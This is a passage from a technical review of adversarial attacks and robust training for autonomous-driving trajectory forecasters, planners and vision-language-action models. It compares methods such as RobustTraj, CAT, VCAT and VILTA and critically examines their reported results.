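An overlapping team, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, developed RobustTraj to get more protection from adversarial training at a lower cost. They began with the inner search. AgentFormer produces several futures by drawing random numbers, and one draw may lead to a right turn while another leads straight on. If each step of the attack uses new draws, its gradients can point towards different errors and the search makes little progress. RobustTraj replaces the draws with their mean, so the same input always gives the same forecast:

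δ = argmax over δ in S of ‖ G(X + δ, ẑ) − Y ‖², with ẑ = μ(X + δ)

Here X is the past path, Y is the recorded future, G is the forecasting network and μ is the mean of the random numbers given X. When the network trains on the perturbed path, it uses random numbers again rather than their mean.

The second difficulty is that a network may learn to ignore a noisy input. Cao, Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that completes a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. After training with adversarial noise on that quarter, it generated the same digit whatever the quarter showed. A forecasting network that failed in this way would produce typical paths regardless of how the vehicle had been moving. RobustTraj counters this with two extra terms in the outer step:

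min over θ of L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + 0.1 · ‖ f(X + δ) − f(X) ‖

The middle term is the loss on the clean path. The last term penalises any change the attack makes to f, the network's internal summary of the past. RobustTraj also adds generated training paths, which a vehicle model makes by shifting recorded paths forwards, backwards, left or right. The model keeps vehicles in their lanes and discourages them from coming too close to one another.

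Cao, Xu and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a small version of AgentFormer. The table gives average error in metres, with attacks of up to one metre.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Adversarial, with random draws in the search | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Adversarial, with the mean in the search | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| The same, with the penalty on f | 2.31 | 4.28 |
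| The same, with the clean loss | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| The same, with generated paths (full RobustTraj) | 2.11 | 3.82 |

Most of the robustness comes from replacing the random draws. The later additions reduced the error under attack by only another half metre, but they brought the error without an attack almost back to its original level. The test attack seems to have used the same mean-based search, which may favour the networks trained on it.

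That attack was also limited only by distance, so it could use paths that no car could drive. Cao, Xu and colleagues repeated the test with the attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which also limits speed and acceleration. These are the errors for the full AgentFormer, again with a one-metre budget.

| Defence | Clean | Distance limit only | Speed and acceleration limits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
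| Ordinary adversarial training | 2.56 | 6.81 | 3.52 |
| Random perturbation and smoothing in training | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| Detection, then smoothing | 2.03 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |

RobustTraj removed over 80 per cent of the error that either attack added, and increased error on clean data by only 9 centimetres. It reduced error by 5.71 metres under the less realistic attack, but by only 1.13 metres under the more realistic one. The other defences did almost nothing against the more realistic attack, or made the forecasts slightly worse. Even with RobustTraj, 51 per cent of forecasts under the distance-only attack strayed too far from the recorded path, compared with 31 per cent on clean data.

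Cao, Xu and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner and attacked a series of consecutive forecasts. The car collided in ten cases when it used the ordinary network and in none when it used RobustTraj. They do not say how many drives they tried, and they seem to have picked these ten because the ordinary network led to a crash. Almost any other network would do better on such a selection. The result therefore shows that better forecasts can prevent these crashes, but it does not give a reliable collision rate.

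### Smoothing, random perturbation and manoeuvres

Zhang, Hu and colleagues decided against adversarial training because it takes too much computation and might not protect against attacks with goals other than those used in training. Their defence relies on attacked paths changing acceleration more often than ordinary ones. Smoothing a path removes some of these changes, and training on randomly perturbed paths exposes the model to similar ones. Against an attacker who knew about the defence, the two methods together reduced forecast error under attack by 26 per cent, but they raised error on unattacked paths by 11 per cent. In the example with the false lane change, the car now needed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 12, although the forecast still showed the other vehicle crossing its path.

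Smoothing can also work without retraining, but the network then receives paths unlike those it learned from. Smoothing every vehicle's path reduced error under attack by 13 per cent but raised error on unattacked paths by 28 per cent. Using a detector to select suspicious paths for smoothing limited that increase to 6 per cent and kept nearly all the benefit. The detector caught 88 per cent of attacked paths but also flagged 27 per cent of normal ones, because ordinary drivers sometimes speed up and slow down abruptly.

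Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, added information about manoeuvres to adversarial training. One part of their network's internal summary represents the choice between going straight, left and right, and another represents time headway, the number of seconds between two successive vehicles passing the same point. Where the recording makes these values clear, training requires the network to get them right under attack as well, and gives them more weight if the attack has changed the apparent manoeuvre.

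The table compares the methods on Argoverse 1, a dataset of recorded city driving. The clean and general columns give the average error in metres. The other columns cover attacks that push the forecast sideways or forwards, and give the error in that direction.

| Method | Clean | General attack | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.43 | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 |
| Smoothing in training | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.45 | 3.23 |
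| Smoothing at test time | 1.68 | 4.32 | 0.75 | 3.54 |
| Random perturbation | 1.54 | 4.62 | 1.09 | 3.24 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.67 | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Semantics-guided | 1.75 | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 |

Semantics-guided training gave the best protection against all three attacks but had the highest error on clean examples. On a newer dataset, Argoverse 2, it raised clean error by about half, from 0.79 to 1.20 metres. Mixing clean and attacked examples lowered clean error on Argoverse 1 but weakened the protection somewhat.

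The semantics-guided method had its largest advantage against attacks it had not trained on. When the networks were trained only on the general attack, their error under the forward attack was 1.45 metres with the semantics-guided method and 2.66 metres with ordinary adversarial training. A version with the same internal structure but no manoeuvre or headway labels had an error of 1.49 metres, so most of the gain in this test came from the structure rather than the labels.

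### Attacks and defences since 2025

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests RobustTraj, semantics-guided training or smoothing on current forecasting networks. In their 2025 review, Yan and Yin list the methods from 2022 and 2023, plus one based on causal inference, and call for more work on black-box attacks.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs to know only whether the forecast has gone wrong by a chosen amount. It starts from an altered path that already causes this error, then moves step by step towards the original path, keeping only the steps that still cause it. Forecast errors grew by factors of 1.9 to 4.2. Attacks meant to suggest a false manoeuvre worked in 41 to 81 per cent of cases, with changes below 0.45 metres. The targets included Trajectron++ and GRIP++, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues had already attacked in 2022.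 The method sets no explicit limits on vehicle dynamics and relies on staying close to the original path to keep the driving realistic.

Some networks resist attack better than others even without special training. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing forecasting networks, includes attacks on four of them. Larger and more varied training sets seemed to help, and so did architecture. The network ADAPT coped well with paths optimised against the other networks, particularly when the changes were no larger than half a metre.

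*Adversarial Perspectives on Security in AI-Driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to drive. Common objects placed in the scene distort the perception system's estimates of other road users, which leads to false forecasts. The proposed defence checks whether the estimated headings remain consistent from frame to frame, and does not retrain the forecasting network.

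Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, tested networks that predict the car's own path from 97 numbers, most of which describe up to ten nearby road users. On a real Audi Q8, small changes to these numbers moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. The predictions did not control the car. The attack also changed the car's own speed and lane position, so the result does not isolate the effect of errors in the data on other road users.

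### When the recorded future is the wrong answer

All of these methods train the model to predict the recorded future even when the observed path has been perturbed. Jiao and colleagues justify this by arguing that the perturbation is small. Their argument is sound when the perturbation is a tracking error, as with the placed objects, because the other vehicle's movement has not changed. It is weaker when a driver has actually followed the perturbed path.

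If an attack moves a vehicle's latest position forward by one metre and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, the vehicle's speed over the last half-second appears 2 metres per second higher. A forecast that continued at this speed would be 13 metres ahead of the recorded path after six seconds, with an average error of 7.5 metres. That forecast would be reasonable if the vehicle had really accelerated. *AdvDO* offers some evidence that changes to the present state matter. When Cao, Xiao and colleagues fixed the vehicle's present position and motion and let the attack change only its earlier path, AgentFormer's error rose to 2.23 metres, compared with 3.39 metres when the attack could also change the present state. About three-quarters of the added error had therefore depended on changing that state.

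As with noise on UniAD's track features, training on such examples could make a network slow to notice a real manoeuvre. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² is only half a metre behind the expected position after half a second, well within the one-metre budget. Adversarial training can therefore pair what looks like the start of braking with a future in which the driver doesn't brake. The clean examples in RobustTraj counteract this effect, and its low clean error suggests that the harm is small on average. But an average over ordinary traffic would hide a delay in the few cases of hard braking. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that forecasts were already worse when vehicles accelerated or braked strongly.

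The perturbation may even make the recorded future impossible. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who intends to turn left but first moves in a way that suggests otherwise. That movement may leave the vehicle unable to turn, in which case a forecast of no turn is correct. Their method perturbs the past and the future together and requires both to be drivable. It can also search for a path on which the vehicle hits the autonomous car although the forecast shows it passing safely. Training the network on these pairs would match each perturbed past with a future that fits it.

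Forecasting thus lies between perception and traffic interaction, because it predicts what other people will do, but these attacks mostly test how a network extends one vehicle's path. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed all the surrounding traffic from their scenes, the error under attack stayed about the same. In *AdvDO*, AgentFormer's average error for vehicles other than the attacker's was 2.03 metres, not far above its usual 1.83. Robustness to these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a network can predict how one driver's move affects another's.

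The attacker's path is also fixed before the car acts, so the attacker cannot respond to the car. The collision tests for *AdvDO* and RobustTraj replayed the surrounding traffic, so, like NAVSIM, they cannot show whether another driver would make room for the car.

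## Can a planner be trained against difficult driving by others?

Unlike a forecasting network, which only predicts where other cars will go, a planner has to act on the prediction, and recordings contain few of the hard cases it needs to practise. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 per cent of real driving time. Researchers therefore produce such cases artificially. The older method moves the planner's own car off its recorded path and trains the planner to return. Newer methods let an adversary steer another vehicle and train the planner to cope with it.

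### Returning to the lane

Competent drivers rarely stray, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting back on course. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes how NVIDIA's engineers dealt with this in the original DAVE-2 by using three cameras behind the windscreen to record the road while a person drove. The left camera's view is roughly what the centre camera would see if the car had drifted to the left. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that the engineers paired such images with steering commands that would return the car to the centre of the lane.

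Software produced further shifts and rotations by warping the image from the nearest camera. The warping works for flat ground but distorts anything above it, including other cars, so it suits lane keeping better than driving in traffic.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) applied a similar idea in Waymo's *ChauffeurNet*, a planner that receives the output of a perception system instead of raw images. They found that plain imitation was inadequate even with 30 million examples, so they perturbed the recorded driving and added losses that penalise undesirable events and encourage progress. Recordings of good driving contain few undesirable events, so these losses would have had little effect without the perturbed examples. The resulting model drove a real car.

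Displacing the car during training teaches the planner to correct its own errors but not how to respond to other drivers' errors, because the surrounding traffic still follows the recording.

### A game between two drivers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, short for Closed-loop Adversarial Training, write the objective as

max over π of [ min over f in F of J(π, f) ]

Here π is the driving policy, the network that turns observations into driving commands, and f determines how the surrounding traffic moves. J is the expected total reward for a drive, which grows with progress towards the destination and falls if the car hits something. The adversary chooses the f that lowers J the most from F, the set of realistic traffic behaviours, and training then adjusts π to raise J again. Adversarial training on images has the same structure, with the pixel budget ε in place of F.

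Reinforcement learning under perturbed observations can also train a driver against an adversary, but it teaches the driver not to rely on false readings rather than to respond to real changes in traffic. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), for example, uses a simulated unprotected left turn to train a driver in alternation with an adversary that applies perturbations.

### Choosing the adversary's path

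*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) changes a recorded vehicle's acceleration and the curvature of its path within set limits, as *AdvDO* later did. It rules out paths that would hit another road user or the self-driving car on its recorded path. A simulator then redraws the LiDAR scan with the vehicle in its new place, and the complete driving system plans a path. A search algorithm uses a score of how bad that path is to choose the next change to try. The most effective search algorithm needed only 75 attempts per scene.

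CAT gets plausible paths from a forecasting network, which proposes 32 possible futures for one opponent and gives each a probability. It compares them with the policy's five most recent drives through the same scene and picks the future with the highest score:

score(i) = P(i) · Σⱼ Q(j) · C(i, j)

P(i) is the probability of the opponent's path i, and Q(j) is the weight of the policy's earlier drive j. C(i, j) is zero if the two paths don't collide and 0.99 to the power k if they first collide at time step k.

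In an invented example, the five earlier drives have equal weights of 0.2. A cut-in with a probability of 0.05 would hit three of them at step 20, so its score is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.82, or about 0.025. A head-on swerve with a probability of 0.01 would hit all five at step 10 but scores only 0.009. CAT therefore picks the cut-in, although the swerve would cause more crashes. The attack changes as the policy changes, because CAT scores attacks against the policy's recent drives.

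*VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained network as the attacker, so the attacker can respond during the drive. The driver is first frozen while the attacker is trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker is rewarded for bringing the driver into situations where the driver can expect little reward, and it gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The attacker is then frozen and the driver is retrained against it. At three simulated junctions, adding the bonus raised the share of drives in which the attacker caused a crash from 22, 7 and 4 per cent to 83, 24 and 46 per cent, probably because the attacker no longer settled early on a few weak tactics.

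*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose vision-language model, to generate the difficult driving. A fixed rule selects the nearest vehicle and assigns it a manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly if it is ahead or cutting in if it is in the next lane. Gemini receives an overhead view of the scene with a simple forecast of the vehicle's path, and edits that path to carry out the manoeuvre. Software smooths the edited path, and a controller drives the vehicle along it within the limits of vehicle physics. When Gemini wrote paths from scratch, they came no closer to the planner's car than the unedited forecasts did.

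### A cut-in at 20 metres and a cut-in at 3

These limits keep the adversary's driving possible, but they don't guarantee that the car can avoid it. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when another vehicle moves into the lane ahead of it, travelling at 12 m/s, so the gap closes at 8 m/s. Both lanes beside the car are occupied, so it can only brake, at up to 8 m/s². Matching the other vehicle's speed uses up 8² / (2 × 8) = 4 metres of the gap.

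If another vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, a car that starts braking after one second has used 8 metres of the gap by then. It uses another 4 metres to match speeds and ends up 8 metres behind. If it waits 2.2 seconds, only 2.4 metres remain when it starts braking, and it crashes. The two choices lead to different rewards, so training can teach the planner to brake earlier.

If the other vehicle cuts in 3 metres ahead, the car crashes even when it brakes fully at once. CAT's reward records only whether a collision happened, so the planner gets the same reward whether it brakes or does nothing. A reward that depended on impact speed would still encourage braking, because full braking halves the impact speed from 8 to 4 metres per second.

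The car could have avoided the second crash only by driving more slowly before the cut-in. At 14 metres per second, it would have closed the gap at 2 metres per second and could have braked in time. Training on many such crashes can therefore teach the policy to slow down whenever a vehicle is in the next lane. Some caution there is sensible, but a car that slows every time will struggle to keep up with traffic.

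Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, address this problem by adding a condition to the adversary's task. It may lower the policy's reward as far as it can, but at least one possible policy must still be able to get through safely:

max over π′ of J(π′, scene) ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum level of safety. Nobody can test every possible policy, so they use a rule-based expert driver to build a set of preferred and rejected scenes, and adjust the scene generator to produce more of the preferred kind. A scene that defeats the rule-based expert may still be avoidable for a better driver, so this approach could discard some useful hard cases. A second network predicts which scenes the current policy can handle, and training concentrates on its weaknesses. The whole method needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the baselines and lowered collision rates in both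 ordinary and adversarial traffic.

Seyam and colleagues instead look for an escape path for every attack. They reject an attack if no path clears the adversary by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, a rule that removed 15 per cent of attacks. In the example, where the car can only brake, the rule requires a gap of at least 16 metres: 8 for the delay, 4 for braking and 4 for clearance. A simulated policy that reacted instantly could survive a cut-in at just over 4 metres. For gaps between 4 and 16 metres, the assumed delay and safety margin determine whether the crash counts as avoidable.

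### Crash rates and completed routes

Zhang, Li and colleagues evaluated CAT with 500 nine-second scenes from Waymo recordings, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. They trained four policies in the MetaDrive simulator. The first faced only recorded traffic. The second faced rule-based attacks, in which the opponent occupied points along the car's route. The third faced attacks that CAT had prepared in advance against the recorded driver, and the fourth faced attacks that CAT updated as the policy learned. For the hard traffic in the test, CAT generated new attacks against each finished policy.

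| Training | Recorded traffic: route completion | Recorded traffic: crash rate | Hard traffic: route completion | Hard traffic: crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 72.9% | 19.9% | 63.5% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% | 15.6% | 56.7% | 30.3% |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 68.9% | 17.2% | 63.5% | 37.0% |
| Attacks updated during training | 72.5% | 13.4% | 67.6% | 28.2% |

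Updating the attacks during training lowered the crash rate in hard traffic by about nine percentage points compared with preparing them in advance, so recomputing the worst case seems to matter for adversarial traffic as it does for pixel perturbations. It also improved driving in recorded traffic, whereas adversarial training often made perception models worse on unaltered inputs. Both 63.5 per cent figures for route completion in hard traffic have the same spread in the paper, so one may be a copying error.

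Training against rule-based attacks lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic by about a fifth, but the policy also completed less of its route, so the crash rate alone overstates the improvement. Dividing crashes by route completion gives roughly 0.25 crashes per full route, compared with 0.27 for the policy trained without attacks and 0.19 for the one trained on updated attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule-based policy as over-conservative. Even the best of the four policies crashed in 13 per cent of recorded scenes, so all four drove poorly by human standards.

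*AdvSim* compares adversarial training with training on difficult real scenes, which most of these studies do not do. Wang and colleagues retrained P3, an end-to-end planner that uses LiDAR, and measured how often its planned path led to a collision within five seconds. Training with *AdvSim* scenes lowered the rate from 32.0 to 17.7 per cent in adversarial scenes and from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent in ordinary ones. Further training instead on difficult scenes from real recordings, without any adversary, lowered the rates to 21.1 and 7.0 per cent. Real data thus achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in adversarial scenes and did slightly better in ordinary ones.

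The adversarial test scenes also appear to come from the search against the original P3. Scenes built to defeat other planners made P3 collide in only 7 to 14 per cent of cases, so any change to the network may help it avoid collisions in scenes built against its earlier version. These tests were open-loop and give no figure for route completion.

The VCAT tests used a simple simulator with just two vehicles at each junction. The table gives the percentage of drives without a crash. The first two rows are calculated from the crash rates the attackers caused before the driver was retrained.

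| Driver | Opponent | Crossing without signals | Right turn at signals | Left turn at signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random starting position | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Original | VCAT attacker | 16.6 | 76.2 | 54.0 |
| Trained on random positions | VCAT attacker | 16.4 | 76.8 | 57.1 |
| Trained with VCAT | Random starting position | 98.0 | 99.1 | 97.3 |
| Trained with VCAT | Attacker trained with TD3 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 93.7 |

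Training against randomly positioned opponents made almost no difference to how the driver performed against VCAT's attacker. The random opponents rarely caused a crash, so the driver had little to learn from them. For the same reason, the VCAT-trained driver's high scores against random opponents don't show that it improved.

The last row is more informative because TD3 is a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from the one used to train VCAT's attacker. At the right turn, the TD3 attacker caused the original driver to crash slightly more often than VCAT's attacker did, so the original driver must have avoided a crash in about three-quarters of drives or fewer. After VCAT training, the driver avoided a crash in 89 per cent. Cai and colleagues don't report the retrained driver's score against VCAT's own attacker, either the original or a new one. They also don't report route completion,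 so a driver that stopped short of the junction could score well.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained *VILTA* in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested it in five, comparing it with VLM-RL, a policy trained without adversarial vehicles, and with their own adaptation of CAT. Their "total" rows add up the towns' percentages, so the table below gives averages instead.

| Policy | Hard traffic: route completion | Hard traffic: crash rate | Ordinary traffic: route completion | Ordinary traffic: crash rate |
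|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 70% | 45% | 83% | 27% |
| CAT, adapted | 69% | 45% | 91% | 20% |
| VILTA | 78% | 35% | 89% | 21% |

VILTA did best in hard traffic, but its own editing method had produced that traffic, so the other policies faced a style of attack they hadn't trained on. The adapted CAT also predicted opponents' paths only two seconds ahead, compared with eight in the original. In ordinary traffic, the two adversarially trained policies were about equal on average, but in Town 05 VILTA crashed in 40 per cent of drives and CAT in 3 per cent. These figures are consistent with ten drives per town for each of three training runs, which would mean about 12 crashes for VILTA and one for CAT.

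Training with more attacks did not always reduce crashes. With one hard scene for every two ordinary ones, VILTA crashed in 50 per cent of difficult drives in its training town, compared with 27 per cent at one for every four and 30 per cent at one for every eight or sixteen. A separate test on nuScenes recordings showed a much smaller benefit than the main results, with VILTA crashing in 34 per cent of hard cases and a policy trained without attacks crashing in 36 per cent.

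### Fine-tuning planners that use cameras

CAT, VCAT and VILTA train policies that receive simplified information, such as an overhead map or a few dozen distance measurements. Attacking a planner that uses camera images also requires video of the altered traffic. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) produces such video by searching for a path that brings another vehicle close to the car, then rendering the scene for six cameras. The average collision rate rose from 0.29 to 3.95 per cent for UniAD and from 0.26 to 7.05 per cent for VAD. In one scene, UniAD predicted that an overtaking vehicle on its right would turn off, and failed to yield to it. Xu, Li and colleagues intend the videos for testing and advise against using them to train a car for the road.

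Scenes like these are a problem for training by imitation because the recorded driver never saw the adversary and so did not react to it. *Challenger* and *AdvSim* both keep only attacks in which the recorded driver's path avoids a collision, which guarantees that a safe path exists. *AdvSim* also uses the recorded path as the correct answer in training. A planner trained on such labels learns to hold its course while another vehicle passes close by, even where a careful driver would slow down.

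Seyam and colleagues avoid this by using their computed escapes as labels. They also tailor their attacks to the planner. Rendering one 5.4-second scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, which is too slow for a search that needs dozens of attempts. So they copy the planner's planning head, the part that turns image features into a path, and train a small network to supply it with features from a plain description of the scene. The search runs on this substitute, and only the final scenes need rendering. Finding 50 scenes took about 30 GPU-hours, whereas rendering every attempt would have taken an estimated 4,300.

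They then fine-tuned only the planning head, on the 50 scenes mixed with ordinary driving. They tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator in which the car meets stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. The collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent for SparseDrive and from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent for DiffusionDrive, and normal driving stayed largely as good as before. This is stronger evidence than a test on a method's own attacks, because NeuroNCAP's scenarios didn't come from the method that produced the training scenes.

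Perception was frozen during fine-tuning, so better detection cannot explain the gain. Before fine-tuning, DiffusionDrive had already detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collisions. Seyam and colleagues classify these collisions as planning failures, but some may have been prediction errors, since a system can detect a vehicle and still forecast its path incorrectly.

The escape labels also have a weakness, because the solver is given the attacker's whole future path, which a driver cannot know. In some scenes, the best escape may depend on a turn that the attacker has not yet begun, so the planner would have to learn an action that nothing in its camera images justifies.

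### What the planner learns about other drivers

To avoid a vehicle on a collision course, a planner must predict the vehicle's path and respond in time. Merging and yielding also require it to estimate how the other driver will respond, and most of these methods give it no practice at that. CAT, for example, fixes the opponent's path before each drive begins, and its derivation assumes that the car reacts to the opponent but not the reverse. The opponent therefore does not respond when the car brakes, accelerates or edges forward.

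VCAT's attacker can react, but it has been rewarded for causing trouble. If the car edges into a gap, most human drivers will slow down to avoid a crash, whereas an attacker may speed up. A planner trained mainly against such attackers could learn that edging forward never works and wait indefinitely at a busy junction. Counting drives that run out of time helps detect this. *PCASim* (2026) reports that training against adversarial vehicles lowered collision rates by roughly 30 per cent on average while timeouts stayed stable.

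CAT, VCAT, VILTA and the method of Seyam and colleagues all train against a single adversary. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that most accidents involve two road users. But a driver merging into dense traffic has to consider several vehicles that also respond to one another. *AdvSim* can control up to five vehicles at once, but P3's collision rate was 32.0 per cent with one adversary and 26.9 per cent with five, perhaps because dangerous behaviour is harder to search for with more vehicles. P3's forecasts became much worse as the number of adversaries grew, which suggests that scenes with more adversaries were harder to predict even though they caused fewer crashes.

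A policy can also overfit to one style of attack. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tests policies against attacks from several generators and finds that each policy tends to do best against the generator it trained with. Policies trained with CAT or with rule-based attacks lost more performance against unfamiliar attacks than a policy trained on attacks of varying intensity.

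The benefit also depends on which planner the training scenes were built against. When Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned DiffusionDrive on scenes built against SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 points, compared with 18.3 points for scenes built against DiffusionDrive itself. If fine-tuning had taught a general lesson about other drivers, the benefit should have carried over better between planners. However, Xu and colleagues found that when one planner failed in a scene, each of the others also failed in 45 to 85 per cent of cases. Planners may therefore share many weaknesses but need different examples to correct them, though some of the overlap may reflect scenes that are hard for any planner.

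VILTA's training comes closest to ordinary interaction between drivers, because the other 19 vehicles in each town run on CARLA's autopilot, which isn't designed to cause crashes. But VILTA's scores don't show what the policy learned from these vehicles, because a policy that brakes for every nearby vehicle can have the same crash rate as one that correctly expects a gap to open. Tests could distinguish the two by measuring how often the car merges successfully beside drivers who would yield if it moved over, or how often it waits when it could safely have gone.

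## Does robust fine-tuning help driving models that reason in language?

Reading the written reasoning of a vision-language-action model (VLA) seems to be a more direct way than measuring crash rates to check what the model predicts other drivers will do, because the text identifies the relevant vehicle and the reason for the action. Research on making these models robust is still at an early stage. Most results on robust training come from robot arms or general image tasks, while driving studies have mainly measured how the models fail.

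### What fine-tuning can change

A developer can retrain a VLA's image encoder, language model or action output, or change only the prompt.

| Part | What it could repair | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Features distorted by noise, patches or weather | Wrong conclusions from correct features |
| Language model | Misread instructions, and possibly faulty reasoning | Objects missing from the features |
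| Action output | Paths that do not match the model's conclusions | Errors in perception and reasoning |
| Prompt | Some errors in how the model interprets the image | Anything the fixed weights cannot do |

Training only the encoder takes much less computation than adversarially training a whole VLA, and the retrained encoder can replace the original directly. But the encoder may not be the weakest part. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) cites a study of robot arms that tested 17 kinds of perturbation and found the action output most vulnerable.

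A better encoder also does little to help a model that detects every vehicle but misjudges what the drivers will do. Retraining the language model or the action output could help, but only if the training data included situations where the model makes this mistake. Adversarial traffic provides such situations for training planners.

### Keeping the features in place

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned the image encoder of OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms. Their attack, EDPA, covers about 5 per cent of the camera image with a patch, adjusted to push the image's features away from those of the unpatched image and to disrupt their match with the instruction.

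The defence keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, E₀, and trains a second copy, E. It starts from a patch of random pixels and repeatedly improves the patch by gradient steps while updating E. With v as the clean image and v ⊕ δ as the same image with the patch, the aim is

min over E of the average of α‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + (1 − α)‖E(v ⊕ δ) − E₀(v)‖²

where α is 0.5. The first term keeps the features of clean images where they were, and the second pulls the features of patched images back to the same place. Every 1,000 rounds the patch starts again from random pixels, so that E does not learn to resist just one pattern.

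Suppose an image's features are just two numbers. The original encoder gives (1.0, 0.0) for the clean image and (0.2, 0.8) with the patch. Before training, the squared distance is zero in the first term and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 in the second, so the loss, which is half their sum, is 0.64. If training moves the clean features to (0.95, 0.05) and the patched ones to (0.8, 0.2), the squared distances become 0.005 and 0.08, and the loss falls to about 0.04. The language model now receives similar features with or without the patch and needs no retraining.

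The target differs from image to image, so E cannot lower the loss by ignoring its input, the way the digit-completing network in the RobustTraj study did. But this training does not train E to add information that the original features lack, which could include any sign that a driver is slowing to let someone in.

The table gives the percentage of simulated robot-arm tasks that failed. The averages cover four groups of tasks, including the long tasks. UPA and UADA are older attacks that target the arm's movements instead of the image features.

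| Patch | Average: original | Average: fine-tuned | Long tasks: original | Long tasks: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 | 48.1 | 49.0 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 | 99.6 | 86.7 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 | 99.6 | 97.4 |

Fine-tuning almost cancelled the effect of a random patch, with very little loss of performance on clean images. It helped much less against optimised patches, and the robot still failed nearly every time on long tasks. Small errors have more chances to add up over a long task, which would be a problem in driving too. UADA, which pushes the commands as far as possible from the correct ones, remained the most damaging attack on average, so protecting the features only partly protected the actions.

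The size of these effects may be specific to robot arms. Xu and colleagues noticed that the optimised patches looked like parts of a robot arm, and they suspect that the encoder had overfitted to the arm because it appears in every training image. Two other models, which have an additional camera on the robot's wrist, resisted EDPA better. A car with six or eight cameras might also be more resistant, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

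### Adding captions

The second method trains the encoder with text as well as images. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared feature space. They then put the encoder into LLaVA, which answers questions about images. They worked with everyday photographs and general image tasks.

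Their visual term pulls the features of an attacked image x′ towards the original encoder's features for the clean image x, much as in the robot-arm method. The semantic term compares x′ with its correct caption P and with the wrong caption N that currently matches it best:

L = max( cos(E(x′), N) − cos(E(x′), P) + 0.2, 0 ) + 0.5 · ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

N and P are the captions' features, and cos measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction. The semantic term reaches zero once the correct caption matches better than the wrong one by at least 0.2. A ten-step PGD attack maximises L within a budget of 4/255, and training then lowers L.

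The training loss has no separate term for clean images. With a pixel budget, the clean image is one of the permitted inputs, so a low worst-case loss implies a low loss on the clean image. A patch always covers part of the image, so training on patched images gives no such guarantee. PGD only approximates the worst case, and considerable drift remained on clean images.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked at 2/255 | Reading text in images: clean |
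|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.3 | 2.5 | 45.3 |
| Visual term only | 48.1 | 29.0 | 26.4 |
| Both terms | 47.5 | 30.1 | 25.2 |

The question scores are average accuracies over four datasets, including the one in the last column. Most of the protection came from the visual term, and captions added about one point. LLaVA lost almost half its accuracy at reading text in undisturbed images, which is worrying for driving because a car with the same weakness might misread a road sign that nobody had attacked. Road signs are simpler and more uniform than the text in ordinary photographs, so the loss on signs could be smaller.

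Captions could in principle describe traffic. A training pair might contrast "the van is waiting for the car" with "the car is waiting for the van", which would force the encoder to preserve that distinction under attack. Wang and colleagues used captions of everyday scenes and did not test this.

### Learning robustness first and the task second

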